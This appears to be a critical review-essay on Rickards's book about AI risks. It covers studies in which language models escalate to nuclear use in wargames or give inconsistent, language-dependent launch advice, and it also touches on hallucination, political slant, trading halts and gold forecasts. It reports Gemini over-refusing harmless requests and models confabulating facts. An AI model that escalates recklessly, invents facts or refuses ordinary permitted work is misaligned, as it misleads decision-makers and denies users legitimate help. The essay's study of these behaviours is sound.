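Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened because the accident rule escalated a slightly less extreme choice. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all to the other models, but it won 75% of its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

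Freedom Financial News, a newsletter to which Rickards contributes, presents the study as support for his nuclear chapter. The study supports his worry about escalation but not his explanation for it. The models constantly guessed at their opponents' motives, often correctly. In one game, Gemini suspected that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast that it would hold back. The models could also stop escalating. Claude once recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive moves for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

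The design also pushed the players towards escalation. They played invented countries in a contest with a winner, and in some scenarios players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a calmer format and got much lower figures. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios in which real countries made the decisions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

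Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of single choices. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably reflects the pressure of a long contest, since GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies.

Jensen and colleagues' most worrying result is that the models' answers were inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of prompts. On 24% of prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also picked a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study had no human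 answers for comparison.

The language a model reasons in can also change its recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Results like these are better evidence of how models play such games than of what they would advise in a real crisis. Still, a model is a poor adviser on a nuclear launch if its answer depends on the language used.

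### Human control as policy

No government admits to planning what Rickards fears. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. Singer cites an American defence law for fiscal 2025 that calls for a human in the loop, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

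In September 2026 two members of Congress asked President Trump to seek Xi's commitment to the same principle (The Hitavada, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*, 2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Other safeguards are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

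Singer thinks the promises were easy to make, because no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. His argument is persuasive for ordinary times, but he may be too confident about extreme ones. In the 1980s Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership, before settling on one that kept officers in a bunker.

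Keeping a human in the loop is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because that person must be willing to doubt the machine, as Petrov did in 1983. Singer worries more that AI will give leaders bad information and guide weapons that leave them less time to question it. He estimates that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

### Invented answers and the training set

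Chapter 5 is about the text that models produce. Rickards does not count confabulation as lying, because a model has no intention to deceive. He compares confabulation to making your own piece to finish a jigsaw puzzle. His best example is a journalist who asked a chatbot for his own biography and read that he had died in 2019. The man wrote obituaries for the *Daily Mail*, so his name often appeared next to reports of deaths.

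Rickards compares the model to a puppy that wants a pat on the head. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI later made a similar argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Training and tests usually give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so models learn to guess. In OpenAI's own results on one test of obscure facts, its o4-mini model almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75% of the time. A small version of GPT-5 declined about half the questions and was wrong 26% of the time, though the two models got nearly the same share of questions right.

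Errors were also common in everyday use. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. Models have improved since, but their answers still need checking. Rickards asks what use the models are if it takes an expert to spot their mistakes. That is a fair question about a biography, but less so about tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

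Rickards blames a different kind of error on the training set. He complains that both *Foreign Policy* essays on Crimea left out NATO's 2008 promise of membership to Ukraine and Georgia, and what he calls the "CIA-aided" revolt in Kyiv in 2014. But the student, who got a B from him, made the same omissions as ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show that they come from anything specific to AI.

There is better evidence that models have a political slant. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 people judge 24 models' answers to 30 questions about American politics. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced this perceived slant.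 These findings don't show whether a particular answer is true.

### The Gemini images and the question of values

In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a picture of a pope, and it drew an Asian woman and a Black man in papal dress. It also drew Black Vikings. Google stopped it from generating images of people, and co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "messed up". Rickards calls Brin's statement disingenuous and insists that Gemini "worked exactly as programmed", because it secretly altered users' requests to make the results more diverse. He calls altering requests in this way "prompt injection", a term that normally means an attacker hiding instructions in text that a model reads.

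Google's explanation, which Prabhakar Raghavan published on the company's blog, partly supports his account. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in response to requests such as a picture of a footballer, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The push for diversity was deliberate, but nothing suggests that Google intended Gemini to produce historically inaccurate images of popes.

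Rickards asks a good question about whose values a model should reflect, and it doesn't depend on his politics. A few companies make choices that affect the answers given to more than a billion users, most of whom can't see those choices. His answer is less convincing. He told Financial Sense that a model should give the best answer it can from its training materials, with nothing erased, yet he also says that those materials are full of propaganda. A company that followed his advice would pass on the slant he objects to.

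### The disputed claims

To show that the technology companies cannot be trusted, Rickards lists subjects on which he believes they suppressed the truth. The evidence is against him on several of them.

Rickards is partly right that COVID vaccines did not stop the virus from spreading, since their protection against infection faded quickly, especially against the Omicron variant. But he also calls the mRNA vaccines "gene-modification therapies" and writes that data now show higher mortality among people who took them. The vaccines do not alter a person's genes. In rare cases they cause heart inflammation, mainly in young men. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID vaccines of all kinds prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year. In a French study of 28 million adults under 60, Semenzato and colleagues (2025) found 25% fewer deaths from all causes among the vaccinated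 over nearly four years. Healthier people may have been more likely to get vaccinated, but the result would be hard to explain if the vaccines raised mortality.

Rickards accurately quotes a 2023 Cochrane review on masks, which found that wearing them in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to respiratory illness. Cochrane's editor-in-chief said it was wrong to conclude that masks don't work, because the trials mostly tested campaigns to promote masks and many participants did not wear them.

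Rickards also accuses the companies of "false narratives" about climate change, which he called a "scam" in the Financial Sense interview. The United Nations climate panel concluded in 2021 that human activity has unequivocally warmed the planet, by about 1.1°C since the late nineteenth century.

The causes of the war in Ukraine are more open to interpretation, and serious scholars share Rickards's view that NATO's expansion provoked Russia. His claim that the war has "little to do with Russian expansion" goes much further. Ukraine was officially non-aligned when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in 2022 it declared four more Ukrainian regions Russian territory. There is no good public evidence that the CIA organised the 2014 revolt.

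These claims divided Goodreads reviewers more than anything else in the book. One called chapter 5 "worth its weight in gold" and advised people to read it if they read nothing else. Another enjoyed the crash scenarios but decided that Rickards was an "anti Vax, climate denying crackpot" and so could not be a reliable source. A third found the political leanings potentially distracting but still thought the book was sound.

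## The book's remedies and Rickards's later forecasts

Rickards says he never describes a disaster without offering a solution. His most specific proposal would change how stock exchanges slow a crash. He also has advice for armed forces, people who use AI, and investors.

### Trading halts and their record

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of trading, but a 20% fall at any time closes the market until the next trading day.

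In a 2026 interview in The Singju Post, Rickards credits the idea to David Mullins, a former colleague who had worked on the official inquiry into the 1987 crash. A halt gave people time to talk, and someone might then offer to buy. Rickards thinks this no longer works because computers control the trading and don't have those conversations.

The present rules have been seriously tested once, in March 2020, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days as the pandemic spread.

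| Date | Time of the halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days the market ended below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts did not end the selling. But the decline never reached 13% on any of those days, although computers already handled most trading. In 2021 a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and Rickards could reply that the trading programs of 2020 were simpler than today's. The panic ended after the Federal Reserve promised on 23 March to buy as many bonds as necessary.

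Rickards also overlooks that people can act during a trading halt even if computers place all the orders. A fund's managers can switch off a program or change its limits, and the Federal Reserve can announce that a speech is fake.

### Filling only part of each order

Rickards compares handling a market crash to braking on ice, where a driver should tap the brakes because slamming them causes a skid. Under his proposal, the exchange would fill only half of each sell order once prices dropped by a set amount, and put the rest in a queue. If prices kept falling, it would fill only a tenth. He calls this approach cybernetics, the study of control by feedback.

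In the earlier example, ten funds all sell after a 3% fall, and each sale deepens the fall by another percentage point. If the rule takes effect at 7%, four funds have already sold and six are waiting. The exchange then fills half of the remaining orders, equal to three full sales, and the fall pauses at 10% instead of 13%.

Three sales are still in the queue. If the exchange releases them into an unchanged market, the fall still reaches 13%. If the delay has attracted enough buyers to halve the effect of each sale, the fall stops at 11.5%. Like a halt, the rule delays sales, and the result depends on whether buyers come in during the delay. Rickards did not explain in the interview when the exchange would release the queue.

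The exchange also needs buyers for the half it fills. In Rickards's worst case there are no buyers, so it cannot fill even a tenth of an order.

Traders would also try to get around the rule. A fund that expects the exchange to fill half its order can ask to sell twice as much. If all six waiting funds did this, they would sell the full amount they had originally wanted to, and the fall would reach 13% without a pause. The exchange could demand proof that sellers own the shares, but checking this during a crash would be hard.

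Traders can also get around it by selling early. As prices approach a trading limit, people hurry to sell while they still can, which pushes prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the "magnet effect", and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing built a model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and therefore more likely to reach the threshold.

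China's experience in January 2016 fits this theory. Its new rule halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. The market closed early on the rule's first day and again three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, however, so the American system may be less prone to the problem. March 2020 offers little evidence either way, because three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening.

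Partial filling might have a weaker magnet effect than a full halt, since sellers could still get some of their money out. But programs can calculate the advantage of selling just before the threshold, and if they all do, the rule will bring their sales closer together.

In October 2026, Rickards still wrote in *When the Robots All Sell* that regulators might have to halt trading until they could restore order. This is compatible with partial filling if partial filling comes first and a halt is the last resort, but he would then be relying on a safeguard he says cannot work.

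### Weapons, information and everyday use

Rickards wants AI kept out of the nuclear kill chain, but he told Financial Sense that it could perhaps be "a resource or some other adjunct". This exception is too wide because it would allow a warning system like the Soviet one that raised the false alarm in 1983.

Rickards's remedy for bias is education, expert knowledge and debate. He would let people see repugnant material and tell them it is repugnant, instead of filtering it out. This works well in a classroom, but someone using a chatbot usually reads the answer alone. If the model is supposed to label repugnant material, its makers must still decide what counts as repugnant, and Rickards does not trust them to make that choice.

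Rickards's advice to ordinary users is easier to follow. He warns them not to treat Siri or Alexa as friends and not to base important decisions on answers they can't check. He isn't against AI, which he expects to find medicines that people would never have had time to discover.

The publisher's page for Rickards's book quotes the Financial Times, which found "a powerful case for better guardrails and limits" on handing decisions to AI. That case is a real strength of the book, and it does not depend on Rickards's particular trading rule.

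Rickards is less clear about who should set the limits. In *The Real AI Threat*, Rickards (2026) agrees that AI needs guardrails but praises President Trump for resisting more regulation. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford audits and safety certificates while smaller competitors cannot, so the rules would protect the leaders. That is a reasonable objection to licensing AI developers, but it does not apply to rules for stock exchanges, and his own proposal would need a regulator's approval.

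### The investment advice

Rickards recommends keeping about 10% of one's wealth in physical gold. He tells investors that owning 50 different shares is not real diversification, because they all fall together in a crash. Sharp (2025), in *Rickards on Existential AI Risks*, gives the fullest version of the portfolio: 20% in shares, up to 30% in cash, 10% to 20% in Treasury notes and bonds, and at least 10% in gold. The rest goes into housing, a little silver and some private investments.

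Each part has a purpose. Cash lets its owner buy cheaply after a crash. Treasury securities gain value if interest rates fall. Gold bars in safe storage are not a claim on a bank, so their owner does not lose them if a bank fails. A gold fund, by contrast, is only a share traded on an exchange. At the end of the chapter 1 story, Nick has only gold left.

Rickards overstates how safe gold is. He says that the US government cannot freeze it and that its price rose 75% in the Great Depression. In 1933 President Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce. The government then raised the official price by 69%, to $35, in January 1934, and people who had obeyed the order did not gain from the increase.

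Gold does not always rise when shares fall, either. It dropped from about $4,147 on 10 November 2026 to about $3,427 later that month, during a sell-off in technology shares. A bullion dealer quoted in *Wall Street abandons bearish bias after gold flirts with $3,800* (Hoffman, 2026) attributed part of the selling to margin calls, which led investors who had lost money on shares to sell gold for cash. Expectations of higher interest rates also pushed the price down.

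Rickards has a commercial interest in this subject. He edits *Strategic Intelligence*, a subscription newsletter from Paradigm Press, and he gave the 2026 interview to the media arm of Miles Franklin, a precious metals dealer. Spreading money across several kinds of asset is ordinary advice, and a tenth in gold is a modest share, so this interest is less a reason to doubt his advice than to doubt the forecasts that draw attention to the newsletter.

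### The "AI Doom Loop" of April 2025

When the book came out, Rickards gave no date for a crash. "I'm not saying it's going to happen tomorrow, I am saying it could," he told Financial Sense.

Ten weeks later, a Paradigm Press release carried by The Manila Times named 11 April 2025 as the critical date. It described a fall of 20% within two hours, followed by another 20%. The release did not mention that the first fall would close the market, so the second could not happen on the same day. It also presented JPMorgan's "Moneyball" as an example of unsupervised AI trading, although the bank had described it as a tool to help fund managers notice their own biases.

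Share prices did fall sharply that month. On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country, and the S&P 500 lost about 12% over the next four trading days. On 9 April he suspended most of the higher tariffs for 90 days, and the index rose 9.5%, its largest one-day gain since 2008. On 11 April, the date in the press release, it rose 1.8%. It ended the month down less than 1%, without triggering a circuit breaker.

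The forecast was therefore close on timing but wrong about the event, and it should not get credit for the fall because it named AI as the cause. Automated trading may have made the swings larger, but a government decision on tariffs started the fall and another reversed it.

The episode also tested the portfolio. Gold fell below $3,000 an ounce in the first days of selling, then set a record above $3,200 by 11 April. Treasury bonds lost value that week, although investors might have expected them to gain.

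### Gold at $10,000

In December 2025 Rickards said it would not surprise him to see gold at $10,000 an ounce before the end of 2026. He defended this in February, when the price was about $5,100, by arguing that each further $1,000 would be easier than the last because it is a smaller percentage gain (50% from $2,000 to $3,000, but 11% from $9,000 to $10,000). He also thought central bank buying limited how far the price could fall.

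The percentages are correct, but they are not a reason to buy. When the price falls, each $1,000 drop is also a larger percentage loss than the one before.

The forecast has gone badly. Gold reached a record of about $5,600 early in the year, according to Kitco News' *Gold price is going to $20,000* (2026), but had fallen almost 39% by late November. The fund manager Kevin Smith told Kitco that two causes were the war with Iran, which raised fears of inflation, and a new Federal Reserve chair with a reputation for favouring high interest rates. Rickards calls gold "the everything hedge" and says it protects against war and inflation, among other things.

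Gold was about $3,793 on 4 December (Kitco News' *Gold climbs toward $3,800, silver gains* (2026)). It would have to rise more than 160% in under four weeks to reach $10,000.

Rickards kept repeating the figure after the price fell. It appears in *The Midterm Meltdown*, a Paradigm video that President Trump shared in July and August 2026. According to *特朗普罕见两度转发重磅警告！黄金年内冲上10000美元？* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, the video also raises the possibility of $20,000 in an extreme currency crisis.

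He was also wrong about Treasury securities. In February he expected interest rates to "drop a lot", which would have raised the price of existing bonds. Kitco News' *Washington will inflate away its $40 trillion debt* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield instead reached 5.34% on 1 October, the highest since 2002. In the same article, Rickards recommends gold for a reason unrelated to AI, which is that he expects Washington to let inflation shrink the value of its debt.

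The basic advice to own some gold has done much better than the forecast. Gold cost just under $2,600 an ounce when *MoneyGPT* appeared and has since risen by nearly half, about twice the S&P 500's gain.

### Rickards on AI in 2025 and 2026

Rickards's warning about markets has hardly changed since the book. In the 2025 interview that Sharp summarises, Rickards said that "trading has been handed over to AI" and called the New York trading floor "half museum, half TV set". *When the Robots All Sell* repeats much of chapter 1.

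Rickards (2026) also complains in *Tech Bros Run the Marxist Playbook* that AI companies trained their models on his nine books. He agreed to accept $37,000 from Anthropic for some of them but had not received the money by late July.

Rickards's views on rogue AI are inconsistent. In *The Real AI Threat* he singles out two dangers, Chinese use of AI to attack the United States and AI models that attack on their own. He then suggests that warnings about the second are a "psyop" by companies that want regulation. Those companies may well have a selfish reason for the warnings, but the warnings could still be true.

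Rickards is firmer about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In September he wrote that it "can never be achieved" because nobody can program abductive reasoning. In October he wrote that it "may never be achieved", though he still expected the money spent on it to be wasted. He now also cites a "Law of Conservation of Information", developed by William Dembski and others, to argue that AI can rearrange existing information but cannot create any.

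This argument is too broad, because it would also mean that mathematicians create nothing new when they prove theorems from known axioms. AI had also produced new mathematics well before Rickards wrote this. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dated from 1969.

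His view that AI shares are a bubble now has more support. He called them a bubble in November 2024, and in September 2026 he advised investors to reduce their holdings but not to bet on a fall, because bubbles can last longer than people expect. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, peaked on 6 October and had fallen 8% by 1 November, according to Kotlikoff's *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (2026). On 4 December it fell another 2.4%, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 7.8%.

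Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links that day's losses to disappointing revenue at OpenAI and a report that Nvidia would miss a deadline for its accounts. Investors were losing confidence in AI as a business, a different danger from the one *MoneyGPT* describes.
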